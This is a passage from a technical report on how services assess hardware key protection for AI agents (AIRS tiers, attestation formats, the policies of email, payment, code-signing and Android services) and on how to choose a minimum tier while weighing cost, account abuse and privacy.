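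The enclave tier needs extra care because it may rely only on trust on first use. A service could accept this tier only from registrars whose published policy requires attestation on every platform, which currently excludes 1id.com.

### A weak second key

The hardest failure to prevent involves a second key that is never shown to the service. An upgrade in AIRS permanently disables an agent's lower-ranked keys, but another key of the same rank can stay active even if it is much easier to copy.

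Suppose an agent publishes packages with a vTPM key and has a backup key labeled "enclave". The registrar accepted the backup on first use, but the key is actually stored in a file, which a thief copies. The publishing rule refuses logins from the enclave tier, but the thief can use the copied key to add their own vTPM to the identity and disable the owner's. The thief can then log in with the new vTPM and publish. The thief could also upgrade the identity with a TPM and appear as sovereign, with the victim's history.

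Every token in this attack would be accurate, because the tier describes only the key in use now, not the keys that authorised its addition. The owner can prevent the attack by not enrolling a weak backup, or by using a sponsor hold, which requires the registrar to release such changes before they take effect. The registry's record can also include when an agent's keys last changed. If services can read that field, they could delay publishing for a few days after a change.

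### Formats that work across vendors

An AIRS tier is useful only to services that support AIRS. Several standards groups are developing formats that would let a service state its requirements without having to interpret each chip maker's evidence. These formats are at different stages.

The most settled format is the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in April 2025. An EAT is a signed set of claims about a device or its software, such as who made it and whether debugging is off. It can carry evidence from the device or a verifier's conclusions about it. Most claims are optional, so parties exchanging EATs also need a profile, an agreement on which claims to include and how to read them.

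Ganesan would use an EAT to carry the assurance level. Drake chose an ordinary web token for the email scheme because mail systems already handle that format, and noted that EAT was most heavily deployed in connected devices. Drake left a formal EAT profile for a possible later revision. Even if both schemes used EAT, a service would still need definitions of "AL2" and "sovereign".

Voit and colleagues try to standardise the conclusions as well. Their verifier rates up to eight aspects of a machine separately, including whether its hardware is genuine, whether outsiders can read its memory and how it stores secrets. Each aspect gets a number that falls into one of four categories: affirming, warning, contraindicated or no claim. Separate ratings can show differences that a single tier hides. For example, a genuine chip with a known vulnerability gets a warning for hardware, while under AIRS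 its key would count as sovereign unless the governance authority had declared the evidence unsafe.

A safe rule has to name the affirming category rather than rely on a numeric cutoff. Standard affirming values run from 2 to 31, warnings from 32 to 95 and contraindications from 96 to 127, so a programmer might accept anything below 32. That would let in 0, which means no claim, and −1, which means the verifier malfunctioned. It would also let in −128, because vendors' own reasons for contraindication use negative numbers.

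The format also describes a whole machine rather than one key. A laptop that keeps its agent key in a TPM but an API key in an unencrypted file would get the worst storage rating, because one of its secrets is unprotected. None of the eight aspects measures scarcity, so a service that wants one identity per device would need evidence from another source.

This work is unfinished. Revision 10 of Voit and colleagues' draft expired on 19 November 2026. The group hasn't necessarily abandoned it, because the revision they published in August 2025 (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2025) also expired, in February 2026, before they replaced it. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a message that puts these ratings inside an EAT, with enough context for an auditor to reconstruct the decision. The May revision of that draft had an expiry date of 27 November 2026.

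Another draft from the same working group, *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2025), fits agent keys more closely. It proposes a common format in which a cryptographic module describes itself and the individual keys inside it. If module makers adopted the format, a service that checks evidence directly could use the same code for many products, though it would still have to decide which makers to trust.

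OpenID for Verifiable Credential Issuance, a protocol for putting digital credentials such as driving licences into a wallet app, already lets an issuer publish the levels of key storage it accepts. The wallet replies with a signed key attestation that lists its keys and their level. The standard levels are basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high, based on how capable an attacker the storage can resist. The OpenID Foundation approved version 1.0 of the protocol as a final specification in September 2025.

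Like the rule above, the issuer's requirement is an explicit list, so an issuer that wants "moderate or better" has to list both moderate and high. The protocol checks the key only when the wallet receives a credential, so a service that relied on the protocol for agents would still need a fresh signature with every request. The service would also have to decide whose attestations to trust, because vendors share the same levels but different companies vouch for them.

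## What minimum key protection do services already demand?

Hardly any service rejects an AI agent for keeping its key in a file. Two small services give agents with hardware keys higher limits or a badge, while the large web-signing and payment schemes mostly check who operates the agent. Stricter rules apply to software publishers, US government logins and Android phones.

### Limits by tier at MailPal and geek.au

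The only services known to use AIRS tiers are Drake's own, geek.au and MailPal, both still in alpha. While geek.au just displays the tier, MailPal uses it to limit how much email an agent can send. In March 2026, MailPal's *Email for AI Agents* listed these limits:

| Tier | Messages per hour | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign and portable | 40 | 100 |
| Enclave | 10 | 25 |
| Declared (software key) | 5 | 10 |

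The page gave no limit for the virtual tier. None of these limits is a minimum tier, because an agent with a software key can still open an account and send mail.

The limits apply to each identity, so a spammer can get around them by opening more accounts. MailPal allows five activations an hour from one IP address. At that rate, a spammer could open 120 software-key accounts in a day, and together those accounts could send 1,200 messages a day. Twelve sovereign accounts could send the same number but would need twelve devices. MailPal also asks each new user a question that supposedly only an AI can answer, but this doesn't stop a spammer who uses AI.

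If every account needed hardware, the sending limit would make ordinary spam unprofitable. The spammer in the earlier example earned $30 per 100,000 messages. At 100 messages a day, an account would earn three cents a day and take more than four years to pay for a $50 token. But the spammer has no reason to buy a token while software-key accounts are free.

MailPal's *Email & Collaboration for AI Agents* justifies hardware attestation by what it would cost an attacker, estimating about $500 to $2,000 for a hardware-backed sender and nothing for a software one. The estimate assumes the attacker buys a whole computer for each identity, but a security token would be enough.

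MailPal's instructions from the spring also let agents send through ordinary mail protocols with an app password. The password is a bearer secret, so anyone who stole it could send from a sovereign agent's account without access to the agent's TPM. The signatures that MailPal's API now requires don't prevent this if ordinary mail connections still accept app passwords. Drake hasn't published spam figures by tier, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits work.

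### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth, the signing scheme for automated visitors to websites, has much larger companies behind it. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, set out the version that an IETF working group is developing in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Their security advice covers replacing stolen keys and using each key for only one purpose, but not where to store keys.

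Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, already checks these signatures. Its instructions for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, start with creating a private key using a standard command that writes it to the file private-key.pem. The operator then publishes the public key and applies to have the bot verified. Cloudflare sets no condition on how the operator stores the private key, and the application includes no evidence of how it is stored.

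Cloudflare's instructions even make hardware harder to use, because they call for Ed25519, a type of elliptic-curve key that few TPMs support and Apple's Secure Enclave doesn't. An operator who wanted hardware protection would probably need a cloud key service, an HSM or a recent security token.

If a thief copies the file, removing the key from the published list may take a day to have full effect, because the sample list in Cloudflare's instructions lets services keep a saved copy that long. Meunier and Major suggest short expiry times for signatures as a faster defence. Short expiry times limit the reuse of old signatures, but a thief with the key can create new ones.

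The lack of a minimum fits the protocol's aim. Meunier and Major want honest operators to be recognisable from one visit to the next, and accept that an operator can abandon one address and set up another. Blocking a misbehaving agent therefore gives a website little lasting protection. A hardware rule would reduce key theft, but it wouldn't make blocking more effective unless it also limited the number of identities.

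The party holding the key is often a company serving many users. In an example from Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a person asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent works through a remote browser from a company such as Browserbase. If that company signs for all its customers, one stolen key exposes all of them. Such a company could also afford better key storage than a file.

### Payment schemes and MCP

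Visa and Mastercard approve agents before merchants are supposed to trust them. VentureBeat reports that Visa vets agents through its Intelligent Commerce programme and that each approved agent gets its own signing key. In Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the merchant's main task is to rebuild the signed text from the request and check the signature with the agent's public key. The page doesn't mention key storage. Visa may set rules for agent operators elsewhere, but a merchant who follows these steps wouldn't learn where the signing key is stored.

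Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before letting it pay with "Agentic Tokens", which make the agent's transactions traceable. Its merchant rules extend Web Bot Auth. According to Mastercard's *API Basics*, developers who want access to its APIs supply a public key, either in a certificate request or through a key generator. A certificate request proves that the developer has the private key, but not that the key is stored in hardware.

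The payment company Adyen tells agent platforms to keep their private signing key secure and not to reuse keys across integrations. That instruction doesn't name a kind of hardware, so a platform could comply by storing the key in a well-guarded file.

The authorization rules for MCP are looser still. The November 2025 revision makes authorization optional. If a server uses it, the agent's software sends a bearer token with every request. Developers must store tokens securely, but the rules don't require hardware or a signing key for the agent.

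Payment networks reasonably check the operator first, because they need to know whom to charge and whom to remove after fraud, and a TPM certificate identifies neither. The lack of a key protection check matters more after a theft, because a thief with a copied key looks like an approved agent to merchants until somebody notices.

### Code-signing keys

The closest thing to a hardware minimum for automated systems applies to software publishers. A code-signing certificate lets an operating system confirm which company published a program. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software companies, sets the rules for issuing these certificates.

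Since 1 June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum's baseline requirements for code signing have obliged every software publisher to create and keep its private key in certified hardware. The hardware must meet at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2, a US government standard that requires devices to show evidence of tampering, or Common Criteria EAL4+. The forum had originally set the date for November 2022. Before the change, publishers with "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, already needed hardware. Others could keep the key on an uncertified USB device if they promised to store the device apart from the signing computer between uses.

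The certificate authority enforces the rule before it issues the certificate. It can send the publisher a token that already contains a key, check an attestation from the publisher's own hardware, or accept a report from a cloud key service or an auditor. The computers that later run the software check only the certificate, so they depend on the certificate authority just as a service depends on an AIRS registrar.

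These requirements are meant to stop attackers from copying keys and signing malware in a trusted company's name. After a break-in at the chip designer Nvidia in 2022, attackers signed malware with two of its stolen certificates. Some versions of Windows could still accept drivers signed with them, even though both had expired.

It is hard to tell how much the rule has helped, because attackers have other ways to get signatures. Some obtain their own certificate by posing as a legitimate company. In March 2025, the news site BleepingComputer reported that criminals were signing malware with three-day certificates from Microsoft's cloud signing service. The keys in that service were well protected, but criminals could still use them to sign.

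The certification level is also an imperfect threshold. One of the TPMs in the TPM-FAIL research was certified at EAL4+ but still leaked keys through the timing of its operations.

Developers mainly complain about cost and automation. A USB token may require a PIN for each signature, and a cloud build server has no USB port for the token. Cloud signing services solve the automation problem for a fee, but the build server then needs login credentials that somebody can steal.

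### The top level for US government logins

NIST's digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63-4, finalised in summer 2025) set three levels of assurance for logins to US government services. The highest, AAL3, requires a phishing-resistant login with a private key that nobody can export. The 2017 edition required a "hardware-based" authenticator instead.

NIST's new wording specifies a non-exportable key, which the guidelines define fairly tightly. The key must be in a separate device or an isolated part of the computer, such as a TPM or a secure element. The main processor must not be able to extract the key or reprogram the component to release it. A key in an ordinary file doesn't qualify, even if software has marked it "not exportable".

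AAL3 excludes passkeys that sync between a person's devices, because syncing copies the private key. These passkeys can still qualify for the middle level, AAL2. The organisation that runs the login must ensure that people enrol the right kind of authenticator. Recovery is harder at AAL3, since a person who loses their only device has no synced copy and must enrol again.

The guidelines cover people and leave out machine-to-machine authentication, so AAL3 does not apply to an agent that logs in for itself. An agency could use the definition of a non-exportable key for its agents, but not AAL3's other requirements, which include a second factor such as a PIN or fingerprint.

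### Android's three levels

Since Android 7.0, released in 2016, an app has been able to ask a phone for a certificate describing one of the app's keys. The certificate gives one of three security levels:

- **Software** means that the operating system alone protects the key.
- **Trusted environment** means that an isolated part of the phone, usually on the main processor, protects it.
- **StrongBox**, which arrived with Android 9 in 2018, means a tamper-resistant component with its own processor, storage and random number generator.

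Android leaves the minimum to each app's server, which checks the certificate chain up to Google's root and decides which levels to accept. The server has to read two fields, because the certificate records separately how the phone protects the key and how it protected the attestation itself. A hardware label for the key is weak evidence if ordinary software produced the attestation.

People have extracted attestation keys from phones and shared them online so that modified phones could pose as unmodified ones. Google publishes a list of revoked certificates, but a server that doesn't check the list will accept the forged attestations.

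For privacy, makers of older phones put the same attestation key in batches that could exceed 100,000 devices, so that the key wouldn't identify one phone. Revoking a leaked key therefore also affects honest owners whose phones share it. Newer phones have their own keys, for which Google issues short-lived certificates, so it can withdraw one phone's certificates without affecting other phones.

### Play Integrity and the dispute over other Android systems

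Many apps leave the judgement to Google through its Play Integrity service. The app requests a verdict and its server decides what to do with it. Unlike key attestation, the verdict describes the phone and its software rather than one of the app's keys. Google made hardware evidence the basis of the verdicts on Android 13 and later, for all apps, in May 2025:

- **Basic integrity** needs an attestation that leads to Google's root, but the phone may run a modified system.
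- **Device integrity** also needs a locked bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) and a system image from a manufacturer whose device Google has certified.
- **Strong integrity** adds a security update within the past year.

Google's stated reasons are fraud, cheating and other abuse by modified apps and devices, which can fool software-only checks. Google has reported that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. Companies that adopt the service probably take other precautions too, so the verdicts may not account for the whole difference.

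The loudest objections come from the GrapheneOS project, which makes a security-focused version of Android that runs mainly on Google's Pixel phones. A GrapheneOS phone has a locked bootloader and can use its hardware to prove which system it is running, but it gets only the basic verdict because Google hasn't certified the system. Its users can lose access to banking and other apps that require a stronger verdict.

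The GrapheneOS developers point out that a certified phone can pass the device verdict after years without security updates, while their fully updated system fails. They argue that the rule protects Google's control over Android more than it protects users. They ask app makers to use Android's own key attestation instead and to add the GrapheneOS signing keys to their list of accepted systems.

The device verdict is hard to defend as a measure of security when it accepts an unpatched phone and refuses a patched one. The strong verdict rejects the unpatched phone but still refuses the patched one. Certification is of some use to app makers, since it shows that a phone has passed Google's compatibility tests and saves them from having to assess each alternative system.

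### Binding browser sessions without a minimum

Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google announced in April 2024, protect logged-in users. Malware often steals login cookies, and because these are bearer secrets, the thief can use the account from another computer. With DBSC, the browser creates a key pair for the session and gives the website the public key. On Windows, Chrome keeps the private key in the TPM. The website issues a cookie that lasts only minutes, and the browser has to sign a challenge with the private key to get the next one.

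A thief who copies the cookie loses access when it expires. Malware that stays on the computer can still use the session there, as with any non-exportable key.

DBSC is designed to give websites little information about the hardware. A site gets a new public key for each session, with no manufacturer's certificate or device number, so sites can't use the keys to track people across the web. Sites also can't verify that a key is in a TPM, since modified browser software could register a key from a file, so they can't enforce a hardware tier. If the computer has no suitable hardware, the browser can fall back to ordinary cookies, and the site can detect that no key was registered.

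### Which of these rules would work for agents?

Code signing is the best model for companies that run agents for many customers. Like software publishers, these companies already identify themselves before they get access. Visa, Mastercard or Cloudflare could ask at that point for evidence that keys are kept in hardware, and merchants and websites could keep checking signatures as they do now. Cloudflare would have to accept more key types if it wanted operators to use their TPMs.

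The model fits a stranger's agent on a laptop less well. No certificate authority has checked the owner's identity, and a certified token may cost more than the agent's work is worth. Android is a closer comparison, because the service faces a large, mixed population of devices and relies on their makers' roots of trust. A rule that accepts only one company's certified systems would let that company decide which agents can work. A service can avoid this by stating the property it needs and accepting any maker who can prove it, as GrapheneOS asks app makers to do.

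Some features of the older rules depend on a person being present. AAL3's second factor, for example, relies on someone entering a PIN or touching a sensor, which an unattended agent can't do. DBSC hides the hardware to protect people's privacy, but a company's delivery agent needs that protection much less, so asking it for attestation is more reasonable. An agent acting for one identifiable person is closer to the browser case.

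Services could follow DBSC's example now by issuing sender-constrained tokens to every agent without requiring evidence of where the key is stored. Operators who keep the key in a TPM would be better protected than those who keep it in a file, and the service wouldn't have to turn anyone away.

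## How should a service choose its minimum tier?

A minimum tier excludes some agents, unlike sender-constrained tokens, which exclude nobody and place little burden on a service. A service that sets a minimum should therefore be able to name the harm that the minimum prevents. The service can then work out which property of a key would reduce that harm and accept the weakest anchor whose evidence shows that property, because a stricter rule would turn away honest agents without making the service safer.

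### From harm to anchor

| Harm | Property that reduces it | Weakest anchor with evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies an agent's key | Nobody can copy the key | vTPM run by a cloud operator the service trusts |
| One party opens thousands of accounts | Each identity requires another device | Security token or physical TPM, checked against an index of used devices |
| Somebody alters the agent's software | A signed measurement links the key to known software | vTPM whose trusted operator signs the measurement |
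| A dishonest cloud operator uses the agent's key | The operator cannot reach the key | Confidential machine whose vTPM code is public |
| Somebody tricks a genuine agent into a harmful act | None | None |

A confidential machine protects only partly against a dishonest operator. The operator owns its servers and could attach an interposer to their memory, so the protection mainly keeps out staff who work remotely. A service with serious doubts about an operator should stop accepting evidence from that operator's machines.

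No key tier protects a service when someone tricks a genuine agent, because the agent signs the harmful request with its own valid key. The service has to limit what the agent may do or ask a person to approve the request.

A marketplace worried about both mass account creation and altered software may need two pieces of hardware. A laptop's TPM is evidence that a key is tied to scarce hardware, and a confidential machine shows which software is running, but no single tier in AIRS or on Ganesan's scale guarantees both. The marketplace could ask for a security token to count agents and a separate measurement of the software. It would have to check the measurement itself, because AIRS doesn't let keys of different rank share an identity.

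If a stolen key would hurt only the agent's owner, the service can leave the choice to the owner. In Ganesan's design, the mandate a person signs for an agent includes a minimum assurance level, and the service checks each login against both that level and its own. The service can keep its own minimum low while cautious owners set a higher one. An agent that delegates work can't lower the owner's minimum.

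### Reading a public interface

Suppose a weather service lets anyone read its forecasts. A thief who copies an agent's key gains little, since the forecasts aren't secret. The main harm is overload, for instance from a scraper that makes millions of requests.

If the service accepted only physical devices, the scraper would need another device for each extra quota. But the rule would cut off most cloud agents to protect data that anyone may read, and the scraper might collect the same forecasts from the public website instead.

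Rate limits work better, but a limit per key isn't enough because software keys are free, and a scraper with 1,000 keys would get 1,000 quotas. A shared limit avoids this. A service that can answer 1,000 requests a second could let all unfamiliar agents with software keys share 300 of them, and keep 700 for agents with a physical device or a long record of normal use. A scraper with 10,000 new keys could then crowd out honest agents in the first group for a while, but not those in the second.

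This service therefore needs no minimum tier. Agents without a key can share the 300 requests too, which also means the service doesn't have to record who reads what.

### Sending email to strangers

For email, the main harm is one spammer with thousands of identities, so a trust anchor is useful if it keeps identities scarce. Drake's advice to be much stricter with virtual hardware follows from this, but the April email draft gives no figures for the thresholds. Drake reserves outright rejection for "high-trust scenarios" but doesn't define them.

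Making identities scarce works best against abuse that earns little per identity, which is more typical of an ordinary inbox than of a high-trust setting. One convincing fake invoice could be expensive for a company, but a fraudster who earns hundreds of dollars per identity can afford a $50 token. The company would do better to keep a list of known suppliers than to reject senders below a minimum tier at its invoice address.

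An ordinary mail server that rejected everything below the portable tier would lose booking confirmations and delivery notices from honest cloud agents. Spammers could also evade the rule by leaving out the attestation. Most people's email carries none, and Drake asks servers not to penalise its absence when a sender seems human, meaning that it sends few messages, varies its language and has real conversations. A language model can imitate all of these, and a spammer could keep the volume low by spreading messages over many accounts. The rule would therefore mostly affect agents that honestly declare what they are.

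A server should therefore never treat an agent that declares a software key worse than a sender with no attestation, or agents would have a reason not to declare it. The tier can instead set a new agent's starting limit. For example, a server might let a new agent with a physical device write to 100 strangers a day and one with a vTPM write to 10. An agent with a software key could write only to people who had written to it first.

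Limiting software keys to replies would prevent a spammer from emailing strangers, however many identities the spammer had. Agents could earn higher limits by sending email for months with few complaints.

A company that gives agents email accounts can be stricter than a receiving server, because no agent can send through it without an account. It could require a physical device, or a sponsor it has verified, before letting an agent send large amounts of email to strangers.

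### Publishing a software package

A package registry needs to guard against both copied publishing keys and malware or injected instructions that get a genuine agent to publish a malicious release. Under Ganesan's example policy, "publishing requires AL2 and human approval", the AL2 hardware prevents copying, and the human approver can catch a malicious request from the genuine agent.

Rate limits help less here than with email. A single malicious release of a popular package can reach thousands of computers within hours, so a limit of one release a day would slow a worm but do little to protect the first victims. Reputation can make things worse, because a thief who copies a respected publisher's key also gets the publisher's reputation. The most trusted accounts are therefore the most attractive targets.

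A waiting period is a better way to admit software keys. The registry could hold releases made with these keys for three days, which would give scanners time to flag problems and the package's other maintainers time to object. This would also delay urgent security fixes.

AL2 adds less protection when a person must approve every release, because a thief with a copied key still needs a signature from the approver's phone. The hardware then mainly protects against mistaken approvals, since a thief without a copy of the key has fewer ways to submit a release for approval.

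Requiring AL2 would also create work for the many projects that publish from ordinary cloud machines, whose vTPMs fit AL1 best. They would have to move to a confidential machine or arrange for a physical token to sign.

### What each publishing rule would cost

A rough calculation can compare these rules. Suppose 10,000 agents publish on the registry, and make the following assumptions, all of them invented:

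- Without any protection, thieves use copied keys for 10 malicious releases a year. Malware or injected instructions on the agents' own machines lead to 5 more.
- Each malicious release costs the package's users $200,000.
- If nobody can copy the keys, 6 of the 10 thefts fail. In the other 4, the attackers adapt by signing on the victim's machine.
- Approvers catch 80% of malicious releases, and their time costs $20 a year per agent.
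- Reaching AL2 costs $500 a year for each of 2,000 cloud agents. If the registry also accepts vTPMs from cloud operators it trusts, only 200 agents have to pay this.

The expected cost of a rule is the number of malicious releases times the loss from each, plus the cost to honest publishers:

| Rule | Malicious releases a year | Expected loss | Cost to honest publishers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
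| Any key | 15 | $3,000,000 | $0 | $3,000,000 |
| AL2 | 9 | $1,800,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,800,000 |
| Any key, with approval | 3 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| AL2, with approval | 1.8 | $360,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,560,000 |
| vTPM or better, with approval | 1.8 | $360,000 | $300,000 | $660,000 |

On these numbers, approval provides most of the benefit. Adding AL2 prevents another 1.2 malicious releases a year, which saves $240,000 but costs publishers $1,000,000. Accepting vTPMs gives the same saving for $100,000, provided they resist copying as well as AL2 hardware does. Adding AL2 to approval would be worthwhile only if a malicious release cost more than about $833,000, and even then the vTPM rule would be cheaper.

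The result depends heavily on how carefully the approvers review requests. If they approved everything without reading it, approval with any key would cost $3.2 million a year, and adding the vTPM requirement would reduce this to $2.1 million. Hardware would then prevent 6 malicious releases instead of 1.2. A registry would therefore have to test its own approvers, for example by sending them harmless fake requests.

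The rate of theft is uncertain too. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those were valid. The figures show that leaks are common, but they don't measure how likely a particular agent is to lose its key in a year. A registry can estimate this better from its own incident records.

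### Agents that cannot qualify

A minimum tier of sovereign or portable excludes most cloud agents, however well they behave. A cloud customer usually can't use the server's physical TPM and can't plug a token into a rented virtual machine. Renting a whole server might help, but its TPM would still support only one sovereign identity.

The main alternative is to set a low entry tier and let agents earn trust over time. Drake argues that this avoids an all-or-nothing barrier to adoption, and wants agents with software keys to start lower and build a reputation. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a related model, the Agentic Trust Framework, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2026. It has four levels, and an agent gains autonomy by demonstrating that it is trustworthy.

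An attacker could exploit earned trust by opening 1,000 accounts with software keys, leaving them for six months and then using them all at once. A service should therefore base trust on evidence that is hard to fake, such as completed payments or replies from established users, rather than on account age.

A good reputation also makes a software key more worth stealing. A service can cap the reputation such a key can earn, then ask the agent to move to hardware. AIRS supports this move by letting the agent keep its identifier and history. The old and new keys must both sign the same challenge, but a thief who has copied the old key could upgrade before the owner does. Upgrading early is safer, while the identity has little value.

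A cloud agent can usually upgrade only as far as a vTPM or an enclave. If a service reserves its highest limits for physical devices, it needs to give these agents another way to qualify, such as a deposit or a verified sponsor.

### Losing the device

Under AIRS, an agent that loses its only device permanently loses control of its identity, even if the cause is an ordinary hardware failure. Drake chose this rule because an attacker could otherwise claim to have lost a device and enrol a new one under somebody else's identity.

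A backup device greatly reduces the risk of losing an identity. Suppose each device has a 3% chance of failing in a year. Of 1,000 agents with one device each, about 30 would lose their identities every year. If each agent has two devices and replaces a failed one within a month, it loses its identity only if both fail within about a month of each other. The chance of that is roughly 6% (either device fails) × 0.25% (the other fails within the next month), or 0.015% a year, so the 1,000 agents would lose one identity about every seven years.

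This assumes that the devices fail independently, which they won't if the backup token is in the same laptop bag. The backup must also have the same rank as the first device, so a key in a cloud service can't back up a TPM.

AIRS also offers an optional hardware lock, which permanently restricts an identity to one device. The owner can't add a backup, so losing the device means losing control of the identity. Drake suggests that an authority certifying surgical robots might accept only locked identities, so that a certified identity can't move to different hardware. The lock makes sense when an identity stands for a particular machine, but most agents are programs that outlive the computers they run on, so a service should rarely require it.

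A service can reduce the loss by letting a known customer move its account to a new AIRS identity. A company with a contract can prove that it owns the account by other means. However, this process can be easier to attack than the key, so it needs checks as strict as those for a new high-value account.

### Who decides which hardware counts

A hardware minimum gives chip makers and cloud operators a say in which agents can use a service. Ganesan acknowledges that the assurance levels ultimately depend on these vendors. In April, Drake's registrar accepted certificates from seven companies: Intel, AMD, Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Nuvoton, Qualcomm and Yubico. Yubico is the only one the draft lists as a source of security tokens, so at that point an agent probably needed a YubiKey to qualify for the portable tier.

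AIRS is supposed to give control of the list of accepted makers to its future governance authority. This would prevent one chip maker from excluding its rivals, but a mistake or a political decision by the authority would affect every service that relies on the tiers.

In the direct mode of Drake's email scheme, each mail server sets its own list of accepted makers. This divides the decision among more parties, but a maker missing from the largest providers' lists would still be excluded in practice.

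A service can accept hardware from any maker that can prove the required property, and it can also offer a route that doesn't depend on hardware. If the service mainly needs to limit mass account creation, as an email service does, a deposit is an adequate substitute. A package registry depends more on vendors because it needs proof that nobody can copy a key, and that proof has no such substitute.

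### What a fingerprint gives away

In the direct mode of the email scheme, every recipient sees the fingerprint of the sender's device. The fingerprint stays the same for the device's lifetime and across every protocol that uses it. Drake warns that authoritarian governments could use fingerprints to work out which organisations run particular agents. Platforms could also demand them to unmask agents that need pseudonyms, such as those that help whistleblowers or protect journalists' sources.

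Fingerprints can also reveal connections between people. If one assistant agent sends calendar invitations for a politician and a lobbyist, anyone who receives invitations from both can see that they use the same agent. Drake suggests giving the agent a separate identity for each person, but in the top two tiers this would also require a separate device for each person.

Drake also suggests showing the tier without the fingerprint by using SD-JWT, a token format that the IETF standardised in November 2025 as RFC 9901. The issuer combines each fact about the agent with a random number, called a salt, hashes the result, and signs a token that contains the hashes. To reveal its tier, the agent sends the tier and its salt along with the token, and the recipient checks that they produce one of the signed hashes. If the issuer didn't use a salt, anyone could find a hidden tier by hashing all five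 tier names. The issuer can also add dummy hashes so that recipients can't count the hidden facts.

This hides the facts, but two services that compare tokens can still recognise the agent, because the token's signature and hashes are the same each time. According to *SD-JWT and Unlinkability*, a message on an IETF mailing list, the default way around this limit has become to issue tokens in batches, so that the agent can use a different one at each service.

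Drake's email scheme uses a new token for every message:

1. The agent hashes the message's headers and text together with the time, and sends the hash to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the agent is still enrolled, and signs a token that includes this hash.
3. The agent attaches the token to the message and reveals only its tier.
4. The recipient checks the signature and recalculates the hash, so nobody can reuse the token for another message.

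The issuer doesn't see the message or its recipients, but it learns when and how often the agent sends. Drake requires the issuer to delete these records within 24 hours. The agent's email address can still link its messages, so the scheme provides anonymity only if the agent also changes its address.

### Hiding the fingerprint or counting devices

When the fingerprint is hidden, a service can no longer spot duplicates itself and has to trust the issuer to prevent them. Drake concedes that only audits could expose a dishonest issuer, and recommends that issuers take part in public logs to make those audits possible.

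Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) lets a service count devices without identifying them. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes the scheme, which the Trusted Computing Group adopted, as a group signature whose anonymity nobody can revoke. An issuer checks the TPM once and certifies a secret number inside it without seeing the number. The TPM can later prove that it holds a certified secret without revealing which one.

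The TPM can also calculate a pseudonym for each service from a secret it holds. In a toy version, the secret is 7, and the TPM raises a number derived from the service's name to the 7th power, divides by 23, and uses the remainder as the pseudonym. If one service's name gives 2, then 2^7 is 128 and the pseudonym is 13. If another's gives 3, then 3^7 is 2,187 and the pseudonym is 2.

If two accounts at the first service both show 13, the service knows they share a TPM. The two services can't tell that their 13 and 2 come from the same TPM, because nobody can work back to the 7 when the numbers are realistically large. If someone extracts the 7 and publishes it, any service can calculate the matching pseudonym and block it, but services can't do this while the thief keeps the 7 private.

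| What the agent shows | Can a service spot one device behind two of its accounts? | Can two services recognise the same device? |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Yes | Yes |
| Tier only, with a new token each time | No | No |
| DAA pseudonym for each service | Yes, if the issuer certifies one secret per TPM | No, if each service uses its own name |

DAA pseudonyms suit a service that wants to limit accounts, and they let it build a reputation for each device. But services can't share a list of blocked devices, so a spammer could use the same TPM once at every service. The agent's software also has to check that each service uses its own name, because two services using the same name would get matching pseudonyms.

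Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found severe shortcomings in the DAA commands of TPM 2.0, including one that weakened protection of the TPM's secret. They also found that some proposed fixes would let a fraudulent TPM hide information in its signatures. AIRS doesn't use DAA, which Ganesan leaves to future work. For now, Ganesan would send services only the assurance level, which reduces tracking but doesn't fully prevent it.

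The choice again depends on the harm. A package registry can ask for a permanent identifier, because publishers usually want users to recognise them. An email service that wants to limit accounts only needs to recognise a device it has seen before, so a different pseudonym for each service would be enough. Until agents can use DAA, such a service must choose between collecting fingerprints and trusting an issuer to count devices.
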